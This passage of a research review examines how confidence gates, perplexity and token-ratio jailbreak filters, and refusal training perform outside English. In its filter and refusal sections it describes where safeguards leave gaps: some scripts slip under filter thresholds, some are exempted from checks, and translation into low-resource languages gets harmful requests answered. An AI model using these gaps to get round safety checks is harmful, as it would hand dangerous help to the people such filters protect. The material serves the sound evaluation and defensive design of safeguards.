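Developers usually make a decision model by fine-tuning an existing language model, called the base. Thirteen of the 25 models use Google's Gemma 4, eight use Alibaba's Qwen3.8, two use the older Qwen3.5, and two combine a Gemma model with a Qwen model. Du and colleagues calculated that language explains 60% of the variation in accuracy loss and the base model explains 34%, mostly because some bases are weak in particular languages. Differences between models with the same base explain only 3%.

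This is clearest in Tamil. The eight Qwen3.8 models lost 13.6 to 17.8 points, while the other 17 models lost 2.9 to 5.7. One developer's Qwen3.8 model lost 15.0 points, while its Gemma 4 model lost 3.0.

This fits both the tokenizer explanation and the training explanation, because a base model comes with both its own tokenizer and what it learned from its training text. In Ghosh and Jyothi's experiments, an earlier Gemma tokenizer handled Tamil much better than Qwen3's. If that is still true of the newer versions, the tokenizer could partly explain the split.

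Comparing models with the same base is more informative. Before any fine-tuning for decisions, Qwen3.5 lost 16.3 points in Tamil, while the two published models built on it lost 4.6 on average. Fine-tuning normally doesn't change the tokenizer, so training can apparently remove most of the loss. However, two models are a small sample, and they ran on different software from the untuned base. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5 themselves on 24,000 examples that included Tamil, it still lost 12.5 points. The teams behind the two published models haven't disclosed their training data, so nobody outside those teams knows what they did differently.

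Tuning seems to matter more for whether confidence follows accuracy. Models with the same base differed much more on this measure, and those differences explain 22% of the variation, compared with 42% for language and 20% for the base. Before tuning, Gemma 4 was 2.8 points less accurate in other languages than in English but no less confident. Fine-tuning on examples in 13 languages left the accuracy loss about the same but reduced the rise in overconfidence outside English from 3.0 to 1.1 points. Huang and colleagues found that instruction tuning usually made calibration worse, so the effect evidently depends on what developers tune a model to do.

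The study didn't examine hidden states, so it can't show whether these models contained more information about their errors than their outputs did. The outputs contained some, since confidence fell about half as much as accuracy.

### Tests translated by language models show a smaller gap

Measuring any of this requires translating the same questions into several languages, and Du and colleagues recorded who did the translating. Accuracy was 4.1 points lower than in English on items translated by people or written in the language, but only 0.6 points lower on items that the researchers had translated with a large language model (LLM).

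Those items covered different tasks and languages, so the researchers also ran a direct comparison. All 25 models answered the same questions from two tests, Belebele and XNLI, in English, in each test's own human translation, and in an LLM translation. Belebele is the reading test that Zhou and colleagues used. In XNLI, models judge whether the first of two sentences implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The table shows average accuracy and the language with the largest loss on the human translation of each test.

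| Questions | English | Human translation | LLM translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele, 13 languages | 98.8% | 94.1% | 97.7% |
| Belebele, Tamil only | 98.8% | 83.5% | 92.6% |
| XNLI, 10 languages | 91.2% | 81.2% | 87.1% |
| XNLI, Vietnamese only | 91.2% | 76.8% | 86.2% |

Accuracy was higher on the LLM translation than on the human translation in all 23 combinations of test and language, and the difference was statistically significant in 12. Overconfidence was usually lower too. A developer who has an LLM translate an English test into Tamil could therefore measure a loss of 6 points where a human translation would show 15, and conclude that the English threshold is safe for Tamil.

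*mmPISA-bench* (2026) found a similar pattern with questions from the PISA school tests in 43 languages. Accuracy on machine translations was no lower than on human ones, and sometimes slightly higher. The paper interprets this as evidence that machine translation doesn't harm performance on such tests. That may be true, but the results by Du and colleagues suggest that a higher score can also mean that the test was easier.

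Du and colleagues think LLM translations are easier because they stay close to the English wording. If so, tests built from them understate the difficulties real users face. Alternatively, some human translations may contain mistakes that change the right answer, in which case human-translated tests overstate the gap. The comparison can't separate these explanations because it included no text originally written in the other languages.

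### When right answers are held back

Yao and colleagues tested three commercial decision models: OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, Microsoft-Decision-1 and Perplexity Decider. They sent each model 1,000 voice-assistant commands in 51 languages from the MASSIVE dataset. The model had to choose what the user wanted from 59 options, such as setting an alarm. The question and the options stayed in English, as they would if a developer wrote them once for all users. The gate accepted answers with a probability of at least 0.9.

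In one example, a user asks the assistant for the time. gpt-6-luna picked the right option in all three languages shown, but with a probability of 0.98 in English, 0.52 in Swahili and 0.30 in Javanese, so the gate accepted only the English version.

To measure how common this is, Yao and colleagues looked only at commands that a model had answered correctly both in English and in the other language. Let $B_L$ be the set of these commands for language $L$, and let $H(u)$ be 1 if the gate accepts that version of command $u$ and 0 if it doesn't. The gap for the language is

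$$d_L = \frac{1}{|B_L|}\sum_{u \in B_L}\bigl(H_{\text{English}}(u) - H_L(u)\bigr).$$

This measure is zero if the gate accepts both versions equally often, and positive if it accepts the English version more often. The researchers set the measure, the threshold and the statistical tests in a written plan before sending the 1,000 commands.

| | gpt-6-luna | Microsoft-Decision-1 | Perplexity Decider |
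|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap over 50 languages | 11.2 points | 11.7 points | 8.6 points |
| Coverage, English | 59% | 75% | 78% |
| Coverage, Swahili | 36% | 41% | 48% |
| Lowest coverage | 27% (Javanese) | 33% (Tamil) | 48% (Welsh) |
| Selective error, English | 5.1% | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Highest selective error | 8.1% (Javanese) | 7.0% (Albanian) | 8.2% (Albanian) |
| Right but held back, English | 22% of requests | 16% of requests | 13% of requests |
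| Right but held back, Swahili | 32% of requests | 33% of requests | 24% of requests |

The gap favoured English in all 50 languages on all three models. Per 1,000 requests, gpt-6-luna's gate accepted about 30 wrong answers in English and 21 in Swahili, but it held back 220 right answers in English and 320 in Swahili. Swahili speakers got automatic answers far less often than English speakers, though they could trust the ones they got about as much.

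Lower accuracy explains only part of the difference in coverage. Yao and colleagues recalculated coverage as if each model had answered 75% of the commands correctly in every language, and coverage was still 6.9 to 9.0 points higher in English than in the average language.

Calibration error (ECE) didn't reveal the coverage gap on gpt-6-luna. Its ECE was 4.0% in English and between 2.2% and 5.7% in the other languages, and the researchers' test detected no difference from English in any of them. The test could have missed small differences, but the main reason is that ECE measures how closely confidence matches accuracy, not how many answers the gate accepts. gpt-6-luna answered 78% of the commands correctly in English and 66% in Swahili. A well-calibrated model should therefore be less confident in Swahili, and a gate at 0.9 will then accept fewer answers. On one of the other two models,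 ECE was detectably higher than in English in only one language, while coverage was detectably lower in 44. On the other model, ECE was detectably higher in six languages and coverage detectably lower in 47.

### Requests written in African languages

The non-English versions of MASSIVE were translated from English, so awkward translations might have made them harder. To test this, Yao and colleagues used 622 requests written by native speakers of 16 African languages, along with human translations into English. The gate still accepted the English translations more often, by 25.0 to 33.4 points depending on the model. The 31 to 40 requests per language are enough to show the direction of the gap but not to rank the languages.

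These gaps are much larger than those on MASSIVE, but this doesn't show that native text is harder than translated text, because the languages here are different and most have little text online. The pattern can even reverse for a language in both tests. On gpt-6-luna, the gap for Swahili was 25 points on MASSIVE but only 5.7 on a larger set of Swahili requests, which the researchers had machine-translated into English.

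The gap might also come from pairing a Swahili command with English options. To test this, the researchers had LLMs translate the question and option descriptions into each language, then ran a smaller version of the test with 150 commands. The gap grew from 8.3 to 18.1 points on gpt-6-luna and barely changed on the other two models.

Since the main test used the same English options for every language, the tokens of the answer can't explain the gap. The tokenizer could still matter through how it splits the command, but the ranking of languages on gpt-6-luna gives this explanation little support. Coverage was lowest in Javanese, written in Latin letters, at 27%, compared with 46% in Tamil and 50% in Burmese, whose scripts tokenizers often split into many small pieces. In the smaller sample, the gap tended to be larger for languages with less data and fewer language tools (a rank correlation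 of −0.57 with a standard rating of resources), though not consistently. This favours the training explanation but doesn't prove it, because the rating probably also reflects how well tokenizers cover a language.

Microsoft-Decision-1 looks more like fragmentation, since its coverage was only 33% in both Tamil and Burmese. Perplexity Decider, however, had 66% coverage in Tamil and 61% in Burmese. *XDecideBench* (Šuppa and Kopčan, 2026) reports that, according to their makers, Microsoft's model builds on a 9-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and Perplexity's on a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.8. Unless Alibaba changed the tokenizer between these versions, the difference in coverage must come from model size or training. Perplexity Decider's accuracy on these commands was also only 6 points lower in Tamil than in English, so Qwen3.8's weakness in Tamil isn't the same in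 every version and task.

### Who gets the larger model

Hossen and colleagues tested gates that pass questions a model is unsure about to a larger model instead of a person. They used three families of small open models (Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2) in English, Bengali, Hindi and Urdu. In each family, a model with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters answered every question first, and the gate then sent the half with the least certain answers to a model with 3 to 4 billion parameters. The gate measured certainty as the difference between the probabilities of the smaller model's two most likely options.

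The researchers pooled all four languages before picking the least certain half of the questions, which amounts to using one threshold for every language. This allowed the share of questions sent to the larger model to differ by language. Across nine combinations of model family and test, the gap between the highest and lowest shares ranged from 3.4 to 30.3 percentage points, and it was largest for Qwen3 on Belebele's reading questions. The last column of the table, calculated from the published scores, shows how much of the possible improvement the system achieved, where 100% means matching the larger model alone.

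| Language | Small model's accuracy | Larger model's accuracy | Sent to the larger model | Accuracy of the combined system | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 72.2% | 88.3% | 28.3% | 81.6% | 58% |
| Bengali | 38.8% | 69.2% | 55.3% | 58.1% | 64% |
| Hindi | 43.0% | 70.4% | 58.7% | 64.3% | 78% |
| Urdu | 40.7% | 69.9% | 57.7% | 61.2% | 70% |

Across the nine combinations, the system sent an average of only 44% of English questions to the larger model, the lowest share of any language, and English accuracy was 1.35 points lower than it would have been with equal quotas. Hossen and colleagues conclude that the system disadvantaged English most clearly overall. Being sent on gives a question a better chance of a right answer here, whereas with a human reviewer it would mean a wait. Whether the difference is unfair depends on what "equal" means. The small Qwen3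 model was already right 72% of the time in English and only 39% to 43% of the time in the other languages, so sending on more of their questions seems reasonable.

In English, the system was also much better at choosing which questions to send to the larger model. Random selection would achieve a share of the possible improvement roughly equal to the share of questions sent on. In English, sending on 28% of the questions achieved 58% of the improvement, about twice what random selection would give. In Bengali, sending on 55% achieved 64%, only slightly better than random. Giving every language equal access to the larger model wouldn't fix the poor selection in Bengali.

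The pattern wasn't the same everywhere. Llama 3.2 sent on 68% of the Bengali reading questions but only 43% of the Hindi ones and 42% of the English ones. In three of the nine combinations, Bengali had the smallest share of questions sent on. On a harder test of knowledge and reasoning, confidence was almost useless in every language. The small Qwen3 model got 63% wrong even among the fifth of questions where it was most confident.

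As in the earlier multiple-choice tests, every option had a single-token label, which leaves the way questions were split into tokens and the models' training as possible causes. The study compared confidence only within small models, and it didn't test whether their hidden states could have been used to better select which questions to send on.

### Why the studies found different harms

Du's and Yao's results differ partly because they measured different things. Yao and colleagues built their main measure from commands that the model had answered correctly in both languages, so it could detect correct answers that the threshold rejected but not wrong answers that it accepted. Du and colleagues counted the errors among accepted answers. They also set the threshold to allow 5% errors in English, while Yao and colleagues used a threshold of 0.9 for every model.

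A smaller test by Yao and colleagues shows that the task matters too. They gave gpt-6-luna 300 sentence pairs from XNLI in each of 15 languages and used the same threshold of 0.9. The last row is calculated from the published accuracy and error counts.

| Out of 300 sentence pairs | English | Urdu |
|---|---|---|
| Answers accepted | 205 | 140 |
| Accepted answers that were wrong | 23 (11%) | 40 (29%) |
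| Right answers held back (approx.) | 64 | 92 |

On voice commands, no more than 8.1% of gpt-6-luna's accepted answers were wrong in any language. On sentence pairs, Urdu had fewer accepted answers and far more errors among them.

Šuppa and Kopčan confirmed the role of the task by testing several decision models with thresholds fitted on English, separately for each task, to allow 5% errors. On XNLI, all six models they could assess made too many errors even in German and French, where between 7.8% and 12.4% of accepted answers were wrong. A repeat with new sentence pairs gave 8.4% to 13.2%. On MASSIVE, errors mostly stayed near 5%, but the gates accepted fewer commands. Jev's gate accepted 46.8% of commands in English and only 10.8% in Swahili. The same models showed both patterns, so differences between models can't be the main reason.

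A plausible explanation is that a misunderstanding affects confidence differently in the two tasks. If a model fails to recognize an important word in a command, many of the 59 options may remain possible, so its confidence falls and the gate withholds the answer. In a sentence pair, the answer can depend on a small word such as "not" or "only", and a model that misreads that word may be just as confident in the wrong one of three options. None of the studies tested this directly.

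Translation may also contribute. If a translator changes the logical relation between two sentences, the answer key is wrong, and a model that reads the translation correctly and answers confidently is marked wrong. In Du and colleagues' direct comparison, the models were overconfident on Vietnamese sentence pairs by 8.2 points with the human translation and 2.4 points with the LLM translation. Šuppa and Kopčan acknowledge that their comparison of XNLI and MASSIVE can't separate the effect of the task from that of translation.

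A developer who checks only one of the two harms can easily miss the other. On voice commands, gpt-6-luna's gate had almost the same selective error in every language, but it accepted 59% of requests in English and 27% in Javanese. On sentence pairs, Yao and colleagues found the opposite problem in laya-multilingual, a small open model. Its gate accepted a similar share of pairs in every language (71% to 83%), but the share of accepted answers that were wrong ranged from 9% in English to 34% in the worst language.

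## Do filters that flag improbable text misjudge non-English prompts?

Perplexity filters block any prompt whose perplexity exceeds a fixed threshold. Machine-generated attack strings usually exceed it, but so can a harmless prompt in a language that was rare in the training data of the filter's model.

But fragmentation can also lower perplexity. GPT-2's perplexity, for example, was lower on Russian than on English. A threshold set for English could therefore block harmless prompts in one language and let almost any prompt through in another.

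### False alarms in an early perplexity filter

*Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (Alon and Kamfonas, 2023) used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of 1,407 machine-generated attack prompts and about 175,000 ordinary ones. Nearly 90% of the attack prompts scored above 1,000, but some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. These were typically single words or short phrases with non-English words, code, mathematical expressions, misspellings or odd symbols. One unexpected token can greatly raise the perplexity of a short prompt.

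The best single perplexity threshold was about 1,000. Alon and Kamfonas also trained a small classifier on perplexity and prompt length. Attack prompts are long because the attack string is added to a complete request, while many ordinary prompts with very high perplexity are short. Adding length raised the F2 score from 87.2% to 94.2%. F2 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are justified, giving more weight to the first. The classifier caught 355 of the 359 machine-generated attacks in the test, but none of the 23 written by people, which read like ordinary text.

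Prompt length may be less useful for telling attacks from harmless prompts outside English. A tokenizer that splits a language's words into many small pieces makes every prompt in that language long in tokens. A harmless request in a language that GPT-2 hardly knows could therefore have both high perplexity and many tokens, like an attack. This is an inference, because Alon and Kamfonas had no separate set of non-English prompts.

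Newer filters still have trouble with code. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a filter for text that a model retrieves, such as emails. The filter worked extremely well on unreadable attack strings but poorly on readable ones. The report also warns of many false alarms on code, web addresses and mathematics.

### The two heuristics in NeMo Guardrails

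NeMo Guardrails is NVIDIA's open toolkit for adding safeguards to applications built on language models. Its documentation page *Jailbreak Protection* describes two heuristics, both of which compute perplexity with a larger version of GPT-2.

| | Length per perplexity | Prefix and suffix perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| What it computes | length of the prompt divided by its perplexity | perplexity of the beginning and of the end |
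| Default threshold | above 89.79 | above 1,845.65 |
| What it flags | long text with low perplexity | text that begins or ends improbably |
| Attacks detected | 31.19% | 49 of 50 |
| False alarms | 7.44% | 0.04% |

The length heuristic seems backwards, since it flags text for being too predictable. It presumably targets long, fluent prompts written by people, the kind that Alon and Kamfonas's classifier missed.

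The length heuristic's false-alarm rate is high for a filter that checks every prompt. If one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, then out of 100,000 prompts it would catch about 31 of the 100 attacks and block about 7,400 harmless prompts. If the attacks were all machine-generated strings, the prefix and suffix heuristic would catch about 98 and block about 40 harmless prompts. NVIDIA says that some of the length heuristic's false alarms were mislabelled examples and many others looked like system prompts, so a simple question-answering service should see fewer false alarms.

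These rates apply to English. According to the documentation, both heuristics are intended only for English and will give "significantly more false positives on non-English text, including code". The documentation gives no figures for other languages.

### Errors in opposite directions

One heuristic flags low perplexity and the other flags high perplexity, so a language can trigger either, depending on how its script affects the score. *Script Sensitivity* (2026) measured the effect of script on perplexity for Sinhala, a language of Sri Lanka that people often type in Latin letters. Pythia-410M, a small open model, had a perplexity of 2.58 on text in Sinhala script and 1,245 on romanised text. Many of the 24 models in the study exceeded 1,000 on romanised Sinhala, and some exceeded 3,000.

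The table combines these figures with the GPT-2 perplexities from *Apples to Apples?*. The last column shows how long a prompt would have to be to trigger NVIDIA's length heuristic, if length is counted in characters.

| Text | Perplexity | Model | Length that triggers an alarm (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 49.8 | GPT-2 | 4,500 |
| Chinese | 32.8 | GPT-2 | 2,900 |
| Arabic | 12.2 | GPT-2 | 1,100 |
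| Russian | 9.5 | GPT-2 | 850 |
| Sinhala script | 2.58 | Pythia-410M | 230 |
| Romanised Sinhala | 1,245 | Pythia-410M | 112,000 |

The perplexities are measured, but the lengths are rough estimates, because NVIDIA uses a different model and perplexity tends to fall as a text gets longer. Even so, the differences are large, and the length heuristic could flag an ordinary paragraph in Sinhala script but an English prompt only if it ran to several pages.

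Romanised Sinhala would almost never trigger the length heuristic, but its average perplexity is above Alon and Kamfonas's threshold of 1,000 and about two thirds of NVIDIA's threshold for prefixes and suffixes. Individual prompts vary around that average, so some harmless ones would probably exceed NVIDIA's threshold too.

The prefix and suffix heuristic may also give little protection in scripts that GPT-2 reads byte by byte. A model that spread its probability evenly over the 256 possible bytes would have a perplexity of 256, far below the threshold of 1,846. The heuristic also checks only strings of more than 20 words, and it counts words by spaces. A long prompt in Thai, Khmer or Chinese may contain few spaces, so the heuristic might not check it. This follows from the documented rule, but NVIDIA reports no test of it.

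Byte fallback doesn't always produce a low score. *Enhancing Robustness of Autoregressive Language Models against Orthographic Attacks via Pixel-based Approach* (2025) compared 100 English sentences with their translations and found that an ordinary language model's perplexity rose steeply in Russian, Chinese, Japanese and Hindi. The paper is mainly about a model that reads text as images, so it may have averaged over a unit other than the token, which would remove the effect of fragmentation. The models also differed. A developer can't predict the direction of the error from the script alone and has to measure it with the filter's own model.

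Replacing GPT-2 with a newer model would help some languages more than others. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) tested three current tokenizers on 33 languages and found that fallback bytes made up between 0.003% and 45% of tokens, depending on the script. Two of them, MiniMax's and MiniCPM5's, split every Lao and Burmese character into bytes.

Some newer filters look for a change within the prompt instead of using a fixed threshold. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) describes a filter that measures the model's entropy on the operator's system prompt, then raises an alarm if entropy on the user's text departs from that baseline for long enough. This adapts the filter to each application but not necessarily to each user. If the system prompt is in English and the user writes in Tamil, the change of language could itself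 shift the entropy.

### Measured rejection rates for an n-gram filter

Direct measurements outside English exist for a simpler kind of filter. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, replaced the neural network with a table of how often one token follows another in a trillion tokens of mostly English text. A filter of this kind doesn't depend on any particular language model, and looking up a count takes very little computation. The probability of a token $w$ after a token $v$ is

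$$P(w \mid v) = \frac{C(v, w) + 1}{C(v) + V},$$

where $C(v, w)$ is the number of times the pair occurred, $C(v)$ is the number of times $v$ occurred, and $V$ is the size of the vocabulary. Adding one to every count keeps unseen pairs from having a probability of zero. The filter computes perplexity over every run of eight tokens and rejects the prompt if any run exceeds 38,276, a threshold that lets through 99.9% of ordinary text.

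To test the filter in other languages, Boreiko and colleagues translated 300 harmful requests that contained no attack strings. The filter doesn't account for meaning, so the results show how it treats ordinary sentences in each language.

| Latin script | Rejected | Other scripts | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish | 68.7% | Russian | 1.0% |
| Hungarian | 60.3% | Japanese | 0.3% |
| Polish | 52.3% | Korean | 0.0% |
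| Czech | 51.7% | Chinese | 0.0% |
| French | 37.7% | | |
| German | 29.0% | | |
| Spanish | 26.3% | | |
| Turkish | 17.3% | | |
| English | 0.3% | | |

Boreiko and colleagues conclude that the filter generalises well on average, though less well to languages with complex word forms. That seems too favourable, since the filter rejects more than a quarter of plain requests in Spanish and more than a third in French. Complex word forms also can't be the main explanation, because Russian and Turkish have them but have lower rejection rates than French. Rejection rates divide much more clearly by script. All eight Latin-script languages other than English had rates of at least 17%, and no language in another script exceeded 1%.

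The formula may explain this, because it gives an unseen pair of tokens a lower probability when the first token is more common. If the first token occurred a billion times in the English text, an unseen pair gets a probability of about one in a billion. If it occurred only 1,000 times, the probability is about one in 33,000, because the formula adds the vocabulary size to the token's count, and Llama 2, whose tokenizer the filter uses, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. A Finnish word consists largely of pieces that are common in English but rarely occur in that order, so the filter penalises it heavily. It penalises pieces of a rare script much less.

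A text made entirely of tokens that never occurred in the sample would have a perplexity of exactly 32,000, which is below the threshold, so the filter would accept it whatever it contained. The near-zero rates for Korean and Chinese may therefore mean that the filter barely checks those languages, not that it handles them well. Fragmentation probably also helps keep these rates low, because the bytes within a character are easy to predict from one another. *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (2025) found that Llama 2's tokenizer fits about two bytes of Arabic or Bengali into a token, which is one Arabic letter or less than one Bengali letter.

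A filter that judges text by token pairs depends on the tokenizer and on the sample of text used for its counts. Boreiko and colleagues say that filters need more balanced samples and tokenizers suited to each language. They didn't test Arabic, any Indian language or any African language.

### Counting characters per token

A filter can also work without probabilities. Some attackers disguise a request with a cipher or an encoding such as Base64, and tokenizers have few long tokens for such text. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) therefore proposes dividing the number of characters in a prompt by the number of tokens and flagging prompts with a low result. In one example, GPT-4o's tokenizer splits a 613-character English passage into 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token. After a simple letter-substitution cipher, it splits the passage into 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token.

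The filter was tested on about 20,000 English prompts and five disguised versions of each. With a separate threshold for each of four tokenizers, it distinguished ordinary prompts from disguised ones with at least 99.7% overall accuracy.

Ordinary text in a heavily fragmented language also has few characters per token. Zychlinski and Kainan examined only two other languages, Chinese and Arabic, and the filter was much worse at separating ordinary from disguised text in both. Chinese is a special case because a single character often expresses as much as several English letters, so even an efficient tokenizer fits few characters into a token.

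Token counts give an estimate of the effect for most languages. *Defragmenting Language Models* found that almost all the languages it examined need between 0.9 and 1.3 times as many characters as English for the same content. The table assumes that each language needs the same number of characters as English, and that English has 4.8 characters per token. Its token counts come from Serval's comparison of translated news.

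| Tokenizer | Filter's threshold | Hindi (estimate) | Khmer (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 2.81 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4o | 2.92 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3 | 2.71 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3 | 2.69 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

On these estimates, the filter would flag typical Khmer text with any of the four tokenizers, and typical Hindi text with Llama 3's and Qwen3's. That holds even if the translations are 30% longer than the English. Hindi is borderline with GPT-4o's tokenizer. Ordinary text in European languages is more likely to pass, but by a smaller margin than English text. For example, *To Each Language Its Tokenizer* (2026) reports 0.314 tokens per character for Croatian with Gemma 3's tokenizer. That is 3.2 characters per token, not far above the threshold of 2.81.

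To avoid these false alarms, Zychlinski and Kainan add a second check that uses GPT-2's tokenizer. The tokenizer splits many non-Latin characters into several tokens, and each token decodes to at least one symbol on its own. The decoded pieces contain more symbols in total than the original text, which shows that the prompt is in another script, not disguised English. In their test, this worked for Chinese and Arabic.

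It only identifies the script, though. Zychlinski and Kainan didn't test disguised text in Chinese or Arabic, so a developer who exempts these scripts from the threshold stops the false alarms but no longer checks text written in them. Exempting scripts also doesn't help with languages written in Latin letters.

Code and mathematics could cause false alarms in English prompts too, because they contain many digits and symbols that take one token each. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* found that, with Qwen3.8's tokenizer, single-byte tokens make up 18% of tokens in English web text, 31% in code and 36% in mathematics. Neither paper measured how often the filter would reject such prompts.

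### Filters that compare meaning

Other filters turn the whole prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and classify that. NVIDIA offers one, *nemoguard-jailbreak-detect*, as an alternative to its heuristics. On a public collection of prompts, it flagged 0.42% of the harmless ones and missed 4.35% of the attacks. It doesn't depend on perplexity, but NVIDIA validated it only on English prompts and warns that it may perform differently on other inputs.

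Such gaps in testing are common. *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (2026) cites evidence that Meta's Prompt-Guard classifier loses effectiveness on translated prompts. *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists 18 earlier defences, only four of which focus on multilingual settings.

Jiang and colleagues trained their own classifier on 11 languages to group prompts by intention instead of language. Its F1 score, which gives equal weight to catching attacks and avoiding false alarms, averaged 97.1% in languages it wasn't trained on. But their main test set had only 30 harmless prompts per language, so one false alarm changes the measured false alarm rate by more than three percentage points.

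## Does uncertainty help where refusals fail in low-resource languages?

When a harmful request gets past a filter, the next protection is the model's own refusal, which developers train mostly in English. Models tend to be less certain in languages they handle poorly, so their uncertainty might help flag harmful answers where refusals fail. That would work only if models were uncertain when they gave those answers.

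### How unequal refusals are

*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies and finds that models remain easier to misuse in low-resource languages. It attributes this mainly to too little training text in those languages, too few judgments from native speakers about which answers are better, and poor transfer of safety training from English. It also lists fragmented tokenization as a factor, but cites no experiment that isolates its effect.

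In 2023, harmful prompts translated into low-resource languages got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time, compared with less than 15% for high-resource languages. But Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, found that simple translation no longer reliably gets past the safeguards of commercial models.

But models still refuse harmful prompts less often in low-resource languages than in English. *LSR* (Faruna, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful prompts in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, a Nigerian language with about two million speakers. With only 14 prompts per language, a single answer changes the rate by seven points, so the ranking of the four African languages is uncertain. Akinode, Li and colleagues created TukaBench, a test with human translations into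 seven African languages, and found that both open and closed models refused less often in these languages than in English.

A low rate of harmful answers doesn't always mean that a model is safe, because the model may have failed to understand the requests. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave ten models 296 harmful requests, each with the address of a web page that would help answer it. They recorded whether the model fetched the page and, if it did, whether its answer was harmful. The low-resource languages in the table are Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole.

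| Models | Fetched the page: English | Fetched the page: low-resource | Harmful answer after fetching: English | Harmful answer after fetching: low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, 3 to 14 billion parameters | 61.7% | 92.1% | 64.3% | 52.7% |
| Open, 27 to 31 billion parameters | 33.1% | 39.9% | 56.0% | 62.8% |
| Closed | 39.1% | 70.9% | 46.5% | 60.7% |

The smallest models gave fewer harmful answers in low-resource languages once they had fetched the page, but mainly on requests they did not understand. When four of them had to answer in Chinese or Hindi, only 40% of the harmless answers the researchers examined were genuine refusals. Another 52% mentioned language difficulties as the reason for not answering or were unusable. The closed models gave more harmful answers outside English, and refusals made up a smaller share of their responses. All four closed models date from 2025,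 so newer ones may do better.

### Harm that models register but don't refuse

A model might answer a harmful request in Swahili because its hidden states don't mark the request as harmful, or because they do but this doesn't lead to a refusal. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested these explanations on three open models in 23 languages. Across the models, the refusal rate for harmful prompts was 87.9% in ten high-resource languages and 43.9% in six low-resource ones (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba).

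They averaged a model's hidden states over harmful prompts in the high-resource languages ($\mu_H$) and over harmless ones ($\mu_N$). The difference gives a direction, and the position of a new prompt's hidden state $h(x)$ along it is the prompt's harmfulness score:

$$v = \frac{\mu_H - \mu_N}{\lVert \mu_H - \mu_N \rVert}, \qquad s(x) = h(x)\cdot v .$$

The score separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC above 85% in most languages, including some where the model rarely refused. But harmful prompts had lower scores in low-resource languages, so fewer of them reached the range where the model usually refuses. A confidence threshold shared between languages can similarly miss harmful prompts in low-resource languages.

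The proposed repair adjusts the model's hidden state without retraining the model. A small classifier measures the hidden state along ten directions of this kind, and its threshold is set using 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts in the target language. If the classifier labels a prompt harmful, the system shifts the hidden state towards refusal. Otherwise, it removes the harmfulness component. The averages below, calculated from the published rates for each language, show the effect in the six low-resource languages.

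| Model | Harmful prompts refused: before | Harmful prompts refused: after | Harmless prompts refused: before | Harmless prompts refused: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 28.8% | 62.7% | 13.5% | 20.2% |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 70.3% | 90.8% | 10.1% | 11.3% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 32.5% | 48.0% | 5.9% | 6.5% |

Some results were poor, which the averages don't show. After the repair, Qwen still answered two thirds of the harmful prompts in Amharic and refused nearly half of the harmless ones in Yoruba. Without examples in the target language, the method made Llama worse than it was before the repair.

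The paper's title is also stronger than its evidence. In 94% of Gemma's remaining failures, the classifier labelled a harmful prompt harmless, so the internal signal was not always clear enough. The harmless prompts were general instructions, so a direction that reflected mentions of weapons or crime, rather than harmfulness, would also separate them well from the harmful prompts. The classifier did transfer to two other safety tests, with a balanced accuracy above 90% for Gemma but only 71% to 77% for Llama.

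*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) found a weaker signal in languages with even less text. A larger Qwen2.5 model complied with 5% of harmful prompts in English, 25% in Belarusian, 88% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik. Ivanova also measured how clearly the model separated harmful from harmless prompts internally. On a scale from 0 (the clusters overlap) to 1 (they are completely separate), the score was 0.36 in English, 0.17 in Belarusian and 0.05 to 0.07 in Bashkir and Tajik. Adding the English refusal direction cut compliance to 1% in Belarusian, but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik.

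The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because clusters that overlap in most respects can still separate along one direction, which is enough for a high AUROC. Yoruba, the only low-resource language in both studies, had poor clustering in Ivanova's test, but Aziz and colleagues found AUROCs far above chance for it and their five other low-resource languages. However, Ivanova tested only one model. Aziz and colleagues did not test Bashkir or Tajik, where refusals are rarest, so their fix may not work in those languages.

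### Why a harmful answer can be confident

Token probabilities measure how likely a model is to produce each possible next token, not whether it should answer. Uncertainty about whether to answer would show mainly in the first few tokens, where the model starts to refuse or comply. Suppose a refusal and a compliant answer each begin with one particular token. If the model gives each token a probability of 50%, the entropy is 0.69 nats. If it gives the refusal token 2% and the compliant token 98%, the entropy is 0.10 nats, and the model will almost certainly comply without showing high uncertainty.

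A harmful prompt whose internal score falls far below the usual refusal range probably resembles the second case. Low confidence may be more common when a model doesn't understand the request, but its answer is then less likely to help an attacker. An alarm based on uncertainty could therefore flag muddled answers and miss fluent harmful ones. Neither Nawal nor Aziz and their colleagues measured token probabilities, so this is an inference.

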